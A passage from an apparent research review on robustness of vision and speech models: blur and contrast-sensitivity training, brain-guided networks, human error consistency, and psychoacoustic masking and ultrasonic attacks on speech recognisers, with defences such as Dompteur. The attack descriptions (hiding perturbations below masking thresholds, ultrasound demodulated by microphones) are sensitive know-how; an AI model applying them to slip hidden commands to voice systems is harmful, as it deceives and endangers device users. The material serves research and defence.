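These results are correlational, but one of the 17 networks provides a direct test. It was an ordinary ResNet-18 whose input passed through a fixed Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, which halves the amplitude of a CIFAR-10 picture at about 4 cycles per image. The blur made the network more robust to both attacks and common corruptions. Among networks with different amounts of blur, accuracy on corrupted pictures was highest at an intermediate strength. Most of the other networks lay close to the curve for these blurred networks, except those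 trained for corruptions, which did better.

On ImageNet, the networks' results fell further from that curve. Two adversarially trained networks relied more on coarse structure than the ordinary one did but were less accurate on corrupted pictures, perhaps because they were also much less accurate on clean ones. Li and colleagues conclude that a simple division into low and high frequencies describes robustness less accurately for larger pictures.

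### Training on blurred pictures

A blur layer removes fine detail from every picture the network receives. A milder approach blurs only some of the training pictures, so that the network learns to manage without fine detail but can still use it. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained three versions of eight convolutional architectures on greyscale ImageNet pictures. One version received only clear pictures. The weak-blur version received about 69 per cent clear pictures and the rest slightly blurred, a mixture based on measurements of how often things are out of focus in daily life. In the strong-blur version, the standard deviation of the blur was 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels, with equal probability.

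Strong blur shifted the networks' internal units towards lower frequencies. The networks chose shape over texture in more than 60 per cent of the answers used to measure shape bias, but people still chose shape much more often.

Blur training improved accuracy on 14 of 19 kinds of corruption, including pixel noise, which the networks had never trained on. Training with strong blur did not help with fog, frost, snow, brightness or reduced contrast. This pattern resembles the trade-off Yin and colleagues found with noise training and supports their view that frequency sensitivity affects which corruptions a network can handle.

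The gains under adversarial attack were much smaller. With a perturbation limit of 0.001 per pixel, about a quarter of one grey level, training with strong blur raised accuracy from 13.6 to 19.6 per cent. In a second test, with an $\ell_2$ limit of 1, accuracy rose from 4.5 to 12.0 per cent. Jang and Tong describe the blur-trained networks as still susceptible to adversarial noise.

Researchers also disagree about how much blur training improves a network's use of shape. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found that training on a mix of sharp and blurred pictures brought a network's tolerance of blur close to that of people. However, it improved the network's recognition of global shape, which requires combining an object's parts into a whole, only slightly or not at all.

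### Imitating the eyesight of infants

Newborn babies see the world blurred, faint and almost without colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures that imitate how vision develops from birth to age 25. As training progressed, they reduced the blur, added colour and let in fainter patterns. They tested every network on unaltered, full-resolution pictures.

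To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, they took the Fourier transform of each training picture and deleted every component whose power fell below a threshold. For the first few years of simulated life, the threshold at age $t$ is

$$T_t=\beta\,(1-C_t)\,P_{\max}$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the power of the picture's strongest component, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a small constant. At later ages, the threshold falls faster than this formula implies. Blur weakens a component because it is fine, whereas this step deletes it because it is weak.

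On a dataset of 1.5 million images, a normally trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34. The full developmental programme raised this to between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the settings. The mildest version reached 65.0 per cent accuracy, 2 points higher than the normally trained network, while an intermediate version with a shape bias of 0.83 was about 4 points less accurate than that network.

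Lu and colleagues then trained networks with only some parts of the programme:

| Simulated development | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast sensitivity also contributed most to robustness against corruptions and attacks. Blur alone helped mainly with blurred and JPEG-compressed images. The researchers argue that removing high frequencies is not enough, because an object's overall shape depends on strong low-frequency components, while weak ones carry little more than texture.

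However, the comparison does not fully separate contrast from frequency. The fine components of a photograph are usually the weakest, so a contrast threshold also removes mostly fine detail. The network trained with blur alone also spent less time with impaired pictures, because sharpness matures earlier than contrast sensitivity. Jang and Tong kept strong blur throughout training and found a much larger effect on shape bias. A fairer test would match the two treatments for duration and for how much of each picture they remove.

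The order of training also seems to matter. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, shape bias was lower, even though the network was trained on the same range of impaired pictures. The study of mixed sharp and blurred pictures found little benefit in going from blurred to sharp. This may be because networks trained in that order soon lose the ability to recognise blurred objects, as Jang and Tong had found earlier. The longer development of contrast sensitivity might protect against such forgetting, but neither study tested this.

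The developmental programme raised accuracy from 11 to 39 per cent under a PGD attack at the highest strength tested. Blur training produced a smaller gain, but the attacks differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. Adversarially trained networks also did well against gradient attacks, but the developmental network outperformed them on random noise and most corruptions, and its training took less than a quarter of the computation. A later study, *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025), used videos instead of labelled photographs and also reports that simulating the development of colour vision and sharpness improved robustness to corruptions.

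### Networks guided by the human brain

If brain-like networks are robust because they rely on coarse structure, then giving an ordinary network the same frequency reliance should make it about as robust. Shao and colleagues tested this in a 2026 preprint, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They started with ResNet-18 networks from earlier work, each trained to classify ImageNet pictures while also matching fMRI responses from one of seven areas along the human visual pathway.

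Guidance from later areas of the visual pathway made networks more robust than guidance from early ones such as V1. Networks guided by random signals, or by brain responses to the wrong pictures, did not show the same benefit, so the improvement depended on something in the brain's responses to particular pictures.

Across the seven guided networks and three controls, the researchers correlated the change in each octave band's share of the perturbations' energy with the gain in robustness. The rank correlation was 0.98 in the human channel, the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image that Subramanian and colleagues had identified by masking. It was 0.87 below 3.5 cycles per image and −0.81 in the highest octave.

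These correlations are very strong, but they come from ten networks and are not independent. Each network's energy shares add up to 1, so a smaller share in the highest octave means a larger share elsewhere. Robustness fell as the share between 7 and 14 cycles per image rose ($-0.67$), so the pattern was not a simple preference for coarse structure.

### Scrambling part of the spectrum

To change frequency reliance directly, Shao and colleagues trained new networks on pictures that were reliable in only one band. Phase scrambling keeps the amplitude of every grating in a picture but moves its bars to a random position. The picture still contains the same energy at each frequency, but the gratings no longer line up to form edges and shapes. If $\phi$ is the original phase of a component and $\phi_r$ a random one, the new phase is the angle of

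$$M e^{i\phi}+(1-M)\,e^{i\phi_r}$$

The mask $M$ is 1 at frequencies to keep intact, 0 at frequencies to scramble, and between 0 and 1 at the edges of the band.

Scrambling frequencies during training leaves misleading patterns in them, so a network that depends on those frequencies makes mistakes. Filtering removes the frequencies instead, so training does not discourage the network from depending on them whenever they are present. In the researchers' tests, filtering changed frequency reliance less precisely than scrambling and did not improve robustness, even when it favoured low frequencies.

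They scrambled 30 per cent of the training pictures for a weak bias and 50 per cent for a strong one. For one set of networks, the scrambling left the human channel intact. For another, it left only frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image intact. Two more sets used masks shaped like Gaussian blurs, one with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels and one with the mixture of widths from Jang and Tong's experiment. A 1.5-pixel blur halves amplitude at 28 cycles per image, the lower edge of the human channel, so the gains in earlier blur studies could have come from either band.

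The training changed frequency reliance as intended, but the effect on robustness did not follow the correlations:

| Frequencies left intact | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Lower, and lower still with a stronger bias |
| Low frequencies | About the same or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some pictures, lowest frequencies in others | Lower |
| All except the human channel | Lower |
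| All except the lowest frequencies | Lower, by a larger amount |

Networks therefore became easier to fool when they learned to rely on the band with a correlation of 0.98. One possible reason is that keeping only the human channel intact scrambles a picture's coarse structure, which holds much of a photograph's energy. Training on these pictures may teach a network to ignore the coarse features that are hardest for an attacker to change. The combined condition does not rule this out, because each scrambled picture kept only one of the two bands.

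The small gains from low-frequency training are uncertain. The paper reports slight gains in its results section, but its methods section describes all the frequency-biased networks as comparable to or worse than the ordinary one.

A second comparison is more informative because the frequency-biased networks were trained in nearly the same way as the brain-guided ones, starting from the same kind of pretrained network. The network biased towards frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image shifted about twice as far towards low frequencies as the brain-guided networks but was no more robust than any of them. The network trained with mixed blur masks shifted up to four times as far and became as robust as the network guided by the lateral occipital area, a fairly late stage of the pathway.

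So a strong low-frequency bias can make a network usefully more robust. But the network guided by the lateral occipital area had reached the same robustness with hardly any shift toward low frequencies, so its robustness must come mostly from something else. The researchers suggest that brain guidance changes how a network arranges pictures internally, drawing those of the same category together and making categories easier to separate. Coarse structure varies less than texture between pictures of the same object, so the network might favour coarse structure as a by-product. In earlier work, they found that imposing only the rough outline of the brain's arrangement gave similar gains in robustness.

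Changing frequency reliance did little to make the networks' internal representations more brain-like. The team measured how differently each network represented every pair among 1,000 photographs, and correlated these differences with those in human brain responses. Most frequency-biased networks scored about the same as the ordinary network. Strong training with mixed blur masks modestly increased the similarity to V1 and the intermediate area V4, but much less than brain guidance did. This modest gain fits Jang and Tong's earlier finding that blur-trained networks predict responses in early visual areas better than ordinary ones do.

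All the networks in the phase-scrambling study were ResNet-18s that distinguished only 50 categories, and the brain comparison used recordings from one person. The researchers changed frequency reliance only by altering the training pictures. In the brain, individual cells' preferences depend partly on how the cells are wired, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that building such preferences into a network might work better. The experiment shows that this kind of training does not reproduce the benefits of brain guidance, but another way of changing frequency reliance might.

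### Blur against an attacker who expects it

A blur layer is the simplest way to build in a preference for coarse structure, but it also changes the gradients that an attacker uses. A defence can appear strong merely because it makes the gradients unhelpful. For a network $f$ behind a blur $B$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture is

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(Bx)\big)=B^{\top}\,\nabla_z L\big(f(z)\big)\Big|_{z=Bx}$$

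For a Gaussian blur, the transpose $B^{\top}$ is the same blur, except near the image's edges. An attacker who differentiates through the blur layer therefore gets a blurred gradient, which points to coarse patterns that will survive the blur.

Li and colleagues used attacks that accounted for the blur. They combined PGD with an attack that searches for the nearest point where the label changes, and kept the smallest perturbation that either found. Fooling the blurred network still took larger perturbations than fooling an ordinary one, so its advantage did not depend on the attacker being unaware of the blur.

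That advantage is limited to small perturbations. Even the mouse-guided network failed at an average of 3.1 grey levels (standard deviation 1.6), so an attack of 8 levels, a common size for CIFAR-10, would probably fool it on almost every picture. Huang and colleagues' low-pass networks failed on almost every picture at that strength. Blur therefore forces an attacker to use a somewhat larger perturbation, but an attacker who adapts to the blur can still fool the network.

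### Making the same mistakes as people

A network could become more human-like without becoming harder to attack. Wolff and colleagues tested similarity to humans by blurring pictures before giving them to a large OpenCLIP model, which they did not retrain.

Their main measure was error consistency, which is how often a model and a person are right or wrong on the same pictures, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. If their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$, chance agreement is

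$$p_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

and error consistency, for an observed agreement of $p_{\text{obs}}$, is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two observers who are each right on 80 per cent of pictures would agree on 68 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, $\kappa$ is 0.12 divided by 0.32, or about 0.38. A $\kappa$ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

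The pictures came from a benchmark of 17 experiments in which people had sorted distorted or stylised photographs into 16 categories after seeing each for 200 milliseconds. The people saw the benchmark's pictures without any added blur:

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
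| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |

The best blur, with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, brought the model's shape bias and accuracy level with people's and closed more than half of the gap in error consistency. The blur must have made the model fail more often on the pictures that people also find hard. If the model had lost the same 6 points of accuracy through random mistakes, its error consistency would have fallen to about 0.24, treating all the pictures as a single test.

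The researchers chose the width of the blur by its score on the benchmark, so part of the gain could come from that choice. They also tried a filter shaped like the human CSF, as measured in people for pictures shown for 200 milliseconds. It reached 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the best blur. Wolff and colleagues infer that blurring works because it gives the model roughly the information that reaches a person's visual cortex in such a brief glimpse.

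This result is hard to reconcile with the human channel. The best blur leaves about 15 per cent of a picture's amplitude at 28 cycles per image and less than 0.1 per cent at 56, so it removes most of the band people supposedly need for recognition. Viewing time may explain part of the conflict, because people had unlimited time in the masking experiment and fine detail takes longer to see. The later reanalysis of that experiment also moved the channel's centre to about 19 cycles per image, where the blur leaves roughly 40 per cent of the amplitude.

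Blurring the test pictures brought models closer to human errors than blur training did. Error consistency for Jang and Tong's networks stayed well below 0.2. A network trained on blurred pictures learns to cope with them, so it may no longer fail where people do. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, did find that noise training raised the correlation between a network's and people's noise thresholds for individual pictures from 0.24 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 between groups of people.

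### Generative models or small pictures

Before the blur experiments, Imagen, a generative model that creates pictures from written descriptions, had the highest error consistency on the benchmark. Jaini and colleagues (2023) used it as a classifier and suggested that its human-like behaviour might come from learning to generate pictures or from the noise added during its training. The first explanation would support the idea that human vision also relies on an internal model of how scenes produce images.

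Wolff and colleagues point out that Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 pixels across before processing it, which removes fine detail much as blurring does. When they shrank OpenCLIP's pictures the same way, its error consistency rose to 0.35, above Imagen's 0.31. Jaini and colleagues had trained a ResNet-50 with Imagen's kind of noise and obtained a shape bias of 0.78. A ResNet-101 without such training reached 0.80 on blurred test pictures.

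These results show that a model can make human-like errors without learning to generate pictures. But the researchers never tested Imagen at a higher resolution, so the results don't establish that shrinking the pictures explains its score. If Imagen's error consistency stayed at 0.31 with full-size pictures, shrinking could not be the explanation.

### Why agreement with people costs accuracy

People make many mistakes on this benchmark, so a model that made none would disagree with them on every picture they got wrong. If people are right on a share $a$ of the pictures, they and this model agree on that share. This is also the agreement expected by chance, so $\kappa$ is zero.

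Wolff and colleagues calculated the highest error consistency that any set of answers could achieve at each level of accuracy. This limit is highest, at 0.674, when accuracy is 67 per cent, and falls to zero as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. The limit is higher than the average agreement between people because a model can match the mistakes that many people share and avoid those that only one person makes.

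The blurred OpenCLIP is well below this limit, so a model could in principle be both more accurate and more human-like. But the unblurred model was already more accurate than people, partly because it used fine detail that they miss in a brief glimpse. Removing that detail made its errors more human-like but lowered its accuracy by 6 points. The study did not test adversarial attacks, so the closer match with people is not evidence that the blurred model is harder to fool.

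## Masked and inaudible sound in attacks on speech recognition

Blurring a picture removes fine detail whether or not a person could have seen it. Sound allows a more exact test because audio engineers have a standard model of which parts of a recording people cannot hear. MP3 encoders use such a model to discard those parts. An attacker can use it to hide changes to a recording from listeners, while a defender can use it to remove inaudible sound before the recording reaches a speech recogniser, which turns speech into text.

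### The limits of hearing

People can hear frequencies from about 20 to 20,000 hertz (Hz), or vibrations per second. Sound levels are measured in decibels (dB), and each extra 10 dB means ten times the power. The threshold in quiet is the lowest level at which a person can hear a tone when there is no other sound. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, use this approximation, with the frequency $f$ in thousands of hertz:

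$$T_q(f)=3.64f^{-0.8}-6.5\,e^{-0.6(f-3.3)^2}+0.001f^4$$

The formula gives a hearing threshold of about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz, −5 dB at 3,300 Hz and 66 dB at 16,000 Hz. Like the eye, the ear is most sensitive to middle frequencies.

A loud sound raises the threshold for hearing other sounds near it in frequency, an effect called masking. For example, a person can hear crickets on a quiet night but not when the television, the masker, is on (Wu and Rajan, 2022, *Catch Me If You Can*). Masking also extends in time. According to *DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021), hearing takes up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover from a loud sound, and a much weaker masking effect occurs just before the sound begins.

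The Bark scale measures how close two sounds are in frequency. It divides the range up to 16,000 Hz into 24 critical bands, which are the kind of channel that Fletcher's noise experiments revealed. One Bark covers about 100 Hz at the bottom of the range, 160 Hz around 1,000 Hz and 900 Hz around 5,500 Hz. Masking spreads over a similar number of Barks wherever the masker lies on the scale.

### Computing the masking threshold

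A psychoacoustic model splits a recording into short overlapping windows and takes the Fourier transform of each to find the level of every frequency in that window. Qin and colleagues use 128-millisecond windows. The model then identifies the maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum that exceed the threshold in quiet and are the strongest components within half a Bark.

The next step is to calculate how far each masker's effect spreads. By their formulas, a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz hides sounds at its own frequency up to about 52 dB. One Bark lower, at about 850 Hz, it hides sounds up to 25 dB. One Bark higher, at about 1,170 Hz, it hides them up to 32 dB, because masking spreads further upwards in frequency than downwards. The upward spread also grows with the masker's level.

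Finally, the model adds the effects of all the maskers to the threshold in quiet. It converts the decibels to powers before adding them, then converts the total back:

$$\theta=10\log_{10}\Big(10^{T_q/10}+\sum_j 10^{T_j/10}\Big)$$

$T_j$ is the contribution of masker $j$ at the frequency in question. Suppose the quiet threshold is 10 dB and two maskers contribute 30 dB each. The powers are 10, 1,000 and 1,000, which add up to 2,010, or about 33 dB. Adding the decibel figures directly would give 70 dB, about 5,000 times as much power.

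The result is a separate threshold for each moment and frequency in that recording, whereas the contrast sensitivity function (CSF) used in vision does not depend on the rest of the picture.

The model still depends on an assumed playback volume, because a digital file has no loudness until someone plays it. Visual comparisons similarly depend on an assumed viewing distance. Qin and colleagues set the strongest component of each recording to 96 dB. This is louder than most people listen, so it gives a cautious estimate of what falls below the threshold in quiet.

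### A limit on audibility instead of size

Early attacks on speech recognisers limited the size of the perturbation in the same way as attacks on images. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner showed that a small perturbation could make a recogniser transcribe a recording as any chosen sentence. They limited how much the perturbation could change any sample of the sound wave, but it still added a faint noise throughout the recording. A listener may hear that noise during a pause, yet miss a much stronger sound beneath loud speech. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Hearing the Unspoken* that such limits are a poor guide to what people can hear.

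A psychoacoustic attack replaces the single limit $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$ with one for each moment $t$ and frequency $k$:

$$p_\delta(t,k)\le\theta_x(t,k)$$

Here $p_\delta$ is the level of the perturbation and $\theta_x$ is the masking threshold of the original recording $x$. The perturbation can have a lot of total energy as long as every part of it stays below the threshold. But the first two studies to use this idea did not strictly enforce the limit, so their listening tests matter as much as their success rates.

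### The first masked attacks

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues tested Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical method. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the system and fed the altered files straight into it, without a loudspeaker or microphone.

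Their attack succeeded in up to 98 per cent of cases on speech when perturbations were allowed to exceed the masking threshold by up to 40 dB. With no such allowance, it worked on 91 of 100 music recordings, though it often needed more computation. Some of the perturbation still exceeded the threshold, because changing one frequency also affects its neighbours. By the researchers' measure, audible noise in speech averaged 3.1 dB with no allowance, compared with 10.1 dB without the hearing model.

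Twenty-two people transcribed the original and altered speech. Their word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in the correct text, was 12.59 per cent for the originals and 12.61 per cent for the altered recordings. Nobody understood the hidden sentences that the recogniser would transcribe. In a separate test of sound quality, listeners rated the masked attacks above attacks made without the hearing model but usually below the originals, so they could often hear a difference.

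Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a recogniser built entirely from neural networks. They altered 1,000 recordings of read speech, and Lingvo transcribed every one as the sentence they had chosen. They then asked online listeners to judge a sample of the recordings, along with versions made by Carlini and Wagner's method:

| Listeners' judgement | Unaltered | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
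|---|---|---|---|
| The recording contains noise | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| It is identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The difference between 19 and 23 per cent was not statistically significant. But when listeners heard the original and the masked version side by side, they picked the original as more natural 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The masked perturbation was hard to notice in a single recording but not completely inaudible.

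The masked attacks always failed when the researchers simulated playing them in a room, where echoes change the sound. Perturbations designed to survive echoes succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time, but every listener heard noise in them. Combining the two approaches gave a success rate of about 50 per cent, and listeners still heard noise in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for unaltered speech. The researchers did not test any of these attacks with a real loudspeaker and microphone.

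Xu, Zhu and Yang (*Disappeared Command*, 2022) used masking in a looser sense, choosing music to cover a command that people might otherwise understand. Their attack on commercial speech services succeeded 81.57 per cent of the time without the music and 69.27 per cent with it. Most volunteers could not make out the command under the music, though they could hear that something was playing.

### Ultrasonic commands

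Some attacks use sound that is too high for anyone to hear. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang et al., 2017) sent spoken commands to phones and other devices on ultrasound, above 20,000 Hz. It tested seven speech systems, including Siri and Alexa, on 16 kinds of device.

The attack works because a microphone's output is not exactly proportional to its input. To a first approximation, an input $s$ produces the output

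$$As+Bs^2$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. The squared term multiplies the frequencies in the input together, which creates new ones at their sums and differences. Tones at 25,000 and 27,000 Hz, for example, produce one at 2,000 Hz. The device then filters out the ultrasound but keeps the new tone, because it lies in the normal range of speech. In the same way, a suitable ultrasonic signal can become a spoken command inside the microphone.

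The hardware causes this gap between people and machines, not anything the recogniser has learned. The recogniser correctly transcribes an ordinary command, which a person could also hear by playing back the recorded signal. Training the network to ignore inaudible frequencies would therefore not help. As in aliasing, high frequencies produce a lower one, but here it happens in the microphone's electronics before the device samples the sound.

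Inaudible commands are still difficult to detect. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) tested an existing detector on nine phone models. The detector's success rate was over 90 per cent on five models but below 63.3 per cent on the other four. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) tested commands close to the ultrasonic range on voice-controlled language models.

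### Whether recognisers rely on inaudible sound

The masked attacks show that a recogniser can be sensitive to sound that people barely hear, but not that it relies on such sound in ordinary speech. One way to test this is to remove the masked components from ordinary speech and see whether the transcript changes.

Wu and Rajan deleted the masked components of speech recordings and tested the results on three recognisers, DeepSpeech, Sphinx and Google's speech service. Averaged over the three systems, the deletions changed the transcripts of 94 per cent of recordings in one collection and 87 per cent in another. The researchers had not tuned the deletions to fool any particular recogniser.

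These percentages count any change in the transcript, even to a single word. The deletions may also have been audible. On one of the collections, the altered recordings averaged 3.1 on a quality scale from −0.5 to 4.5, just above the 3.0 that the researchers treat as good. It is also unclear whether every deleted component was masked, because the paper at one point uses that term for everything except the maskers.

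Eisenhofer and colleagues ran a more informative test by also training Kaldi on filtered speech. Their filter removes every component below the masking threshold. For some networks, they also removed frequencies below 200 and above 7,000 Hz, where there is little speech. The table shows the word error rates:

| Training | Ordinary speech | Speech without inaudible parts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.90% | 8.74% |
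| Inaudible parts removed | 6.20% | 6.50% |
| Inaudible parts and extreme frequencies removed | 6.33% | 6.10% |

The ordinary recogniser made almost 50% more errors when the inaudible parts of the sound were missing, but a recogniser trained without those parts did nearly as well as the ordinary one. Jo and Bengio found the same pattern in images, where a network came to depend on fine detail that it hardly needed.

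The extra errors may come from extreme input values rather than missing information. Recognisers like Kaldi usually work with the logarithm of each component's strength, so setting a component to zero can produce an extreme value that never occurred in training. The differences between the trained systems are also small, and each figure is the best of three training runs, tested on only 333 sentences.

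### A recogniser that ignores what people cannot hear

Eisenhofer and colleagues built their defence, Dompteur, on the recogniser in the last row of the table. They accept that an attacker with full knowledge of a system will probably find some way to fool it, so they aim to make the attack loud enough for people to notice.

The filter has an adjustable margin. At 0 dB it removes only sounds that are inaudible according to the hearing model. At 12 dB it also removes components up to 12 dB above the masking threshold, many of which people can hear. A larger margin reduces accuracy on ordinary speech. With the limits at 200 and 7,000 Hz, the word error rate was 6.10 per cent at 0 dB and 7.83 per cent at 14 dB, compared with 5.90 per cent for unmodified Kaldi.

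An attack that hid its perturbation below the masking threshold never worked against Dompteur, since the filter removed it. The researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and tried to make 50 recordings produce the same false sentence. The last column shows the average ratio of speech to added noise for the successful attacks. At 0 dB the two have equal energy, and a negative figure means that the noise has more:

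| System | Successful attacks out of 50 | Speech compared with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, masked attack | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Dompteur, margin of 0 dB | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, margin of 6 dB | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin of 9 dB | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, margin of 12 dB | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, margin of 14 dB | 0 | – |

The row for a 0 dB margin is the most direct test of whether inaudible sound causes the weakness. At this margin, the recogniser received nothing that the model classed as inaudible, but the attack still worked on all 50 recordings. The noise it needed was only 2.4 dB stronger than for the attack without masking against Kaldi. An attacker can therefore hide a perturbation in inaudible sound, but removing that sound leaves most of the recogniser's vulnerability in place.

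Strong protection appeared only when the filter also removed much of the audible sound. The paper's main result is that Dompteur forces an attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. This figure compares the masked attack on Kaldi with attacks on Dompteur at a margin of 12 dB. Only two attacks succeeded at that margin, so the average is based on two recordings.

The drop in successful attacks may also overstate the protection. The filter sets weak components to zero, which makes the attacker's gradient zero for them too, so the gradient does not show that making a deleted component louder would bring it back. An attack that did not depend on these gradients might do better, and Eisenhofer and colleagues call for tests of new attack strategies.

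To check that the noise was noticeable, the researchers recruited 355 people online to rate the sound quality of speech, music and birdsong. Attacks on Dompteur sounded clearly worse than masked attacks on Kaldi. But the listeners could compare each recording with the original, so the ratings don't show how often someone who heard only the altered version would become suspicious. The noise also didn't sound like the false sentence, so a listener who noticed it still wouldn't know what the recogniser had transcribed.

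### Limiting the range of frequencies

A simpler defence is to remove a fixed range of frequencies, without using a hearing model. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested this on 20 recordings. The attack succeeded on 18 when they kept only 300 to 7,000 Hz, and on 11 when they kept only 300 to 3,000 Hz. The successful attacks needed about the same amount of noise in both cases. The attacker put the perturbation into the remaining frequencies, as attackers do with images when a defence removes fine detail.

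*ALIF* (2024) reports a similar result for commercial recognisers. It found that reducing the sampling rate to 12,000 samples a second, which removes everything above 6,000 Hz, was effective against earlier attacks, whose perturbations were at high frequencies. An attack concentrated in the frequency range of speech still succeeded 38.64 per cent of the time, in a test with about ten recordings. Three kinds of frequency filtering stopped that attack, but the researchers applied them to existing recordings, so the attack had not been adapted to them.

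### Newer speech models

Kaldi and Lingvo are old systems. More recent studies show that newer speech networks are still easy to disrupt, though not all of these studies test whether people can hear the perturbation.

*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), the closest to the early masking work, tested four leading networks for removing background noise from speech. Perturbations kept below the masking threshold made all four produce unintelligible output from both nearly clean recordings and noisy ones with echoes. The researchers had audio and multimedia experts transcribe the output and compare the altered inputs with the originals. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) used the same kind of limit on similar systems, but with tolerances of up to 40 dB, so not all of its perturbations were meant to be inaudible.

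Xie and colleagues attacked wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser that first learns from unlabelled speech. A perturbation with one hundredth of the speech's energy raised the recogniser's word error rate from 2.05 to 35.6 per cent. But they limited the perturbation's energy rather than its audibility, so the result does not show whether the recogniser reacts to sound that people cannot hear. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) reports that attacks on smaller models of Whisper, a recogniser trained on about 680,000 hours of speech, can be made less audible while keeping most of their effect.

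*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) tested masked perturbations outside a simulation, using a portable speaker and a laptop's built-in microphone. The attack balances masking against other goals rather than enforcing a strict limit, so a successful perturbation can still be audible.

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) studied attacks on audio-language models, which take in sound and answer in words, and found that the perturbations were spread across many frequencies instead of concentrated in one band. If this is typical, removing any single band would probably leave much of the perturbation in place.

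*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026), which reviews defences for speech models, considers adversarial training the strongest in practice, although it multiplies the computation needed for training. Attackers can get past methods that clean the sound first if they can compute gradients through the cleaning step. Another approach adds random noise to the input and combines the results, which can guarantee a recogniser's transcript against perturbations up to a certain size but raises the word error rate.
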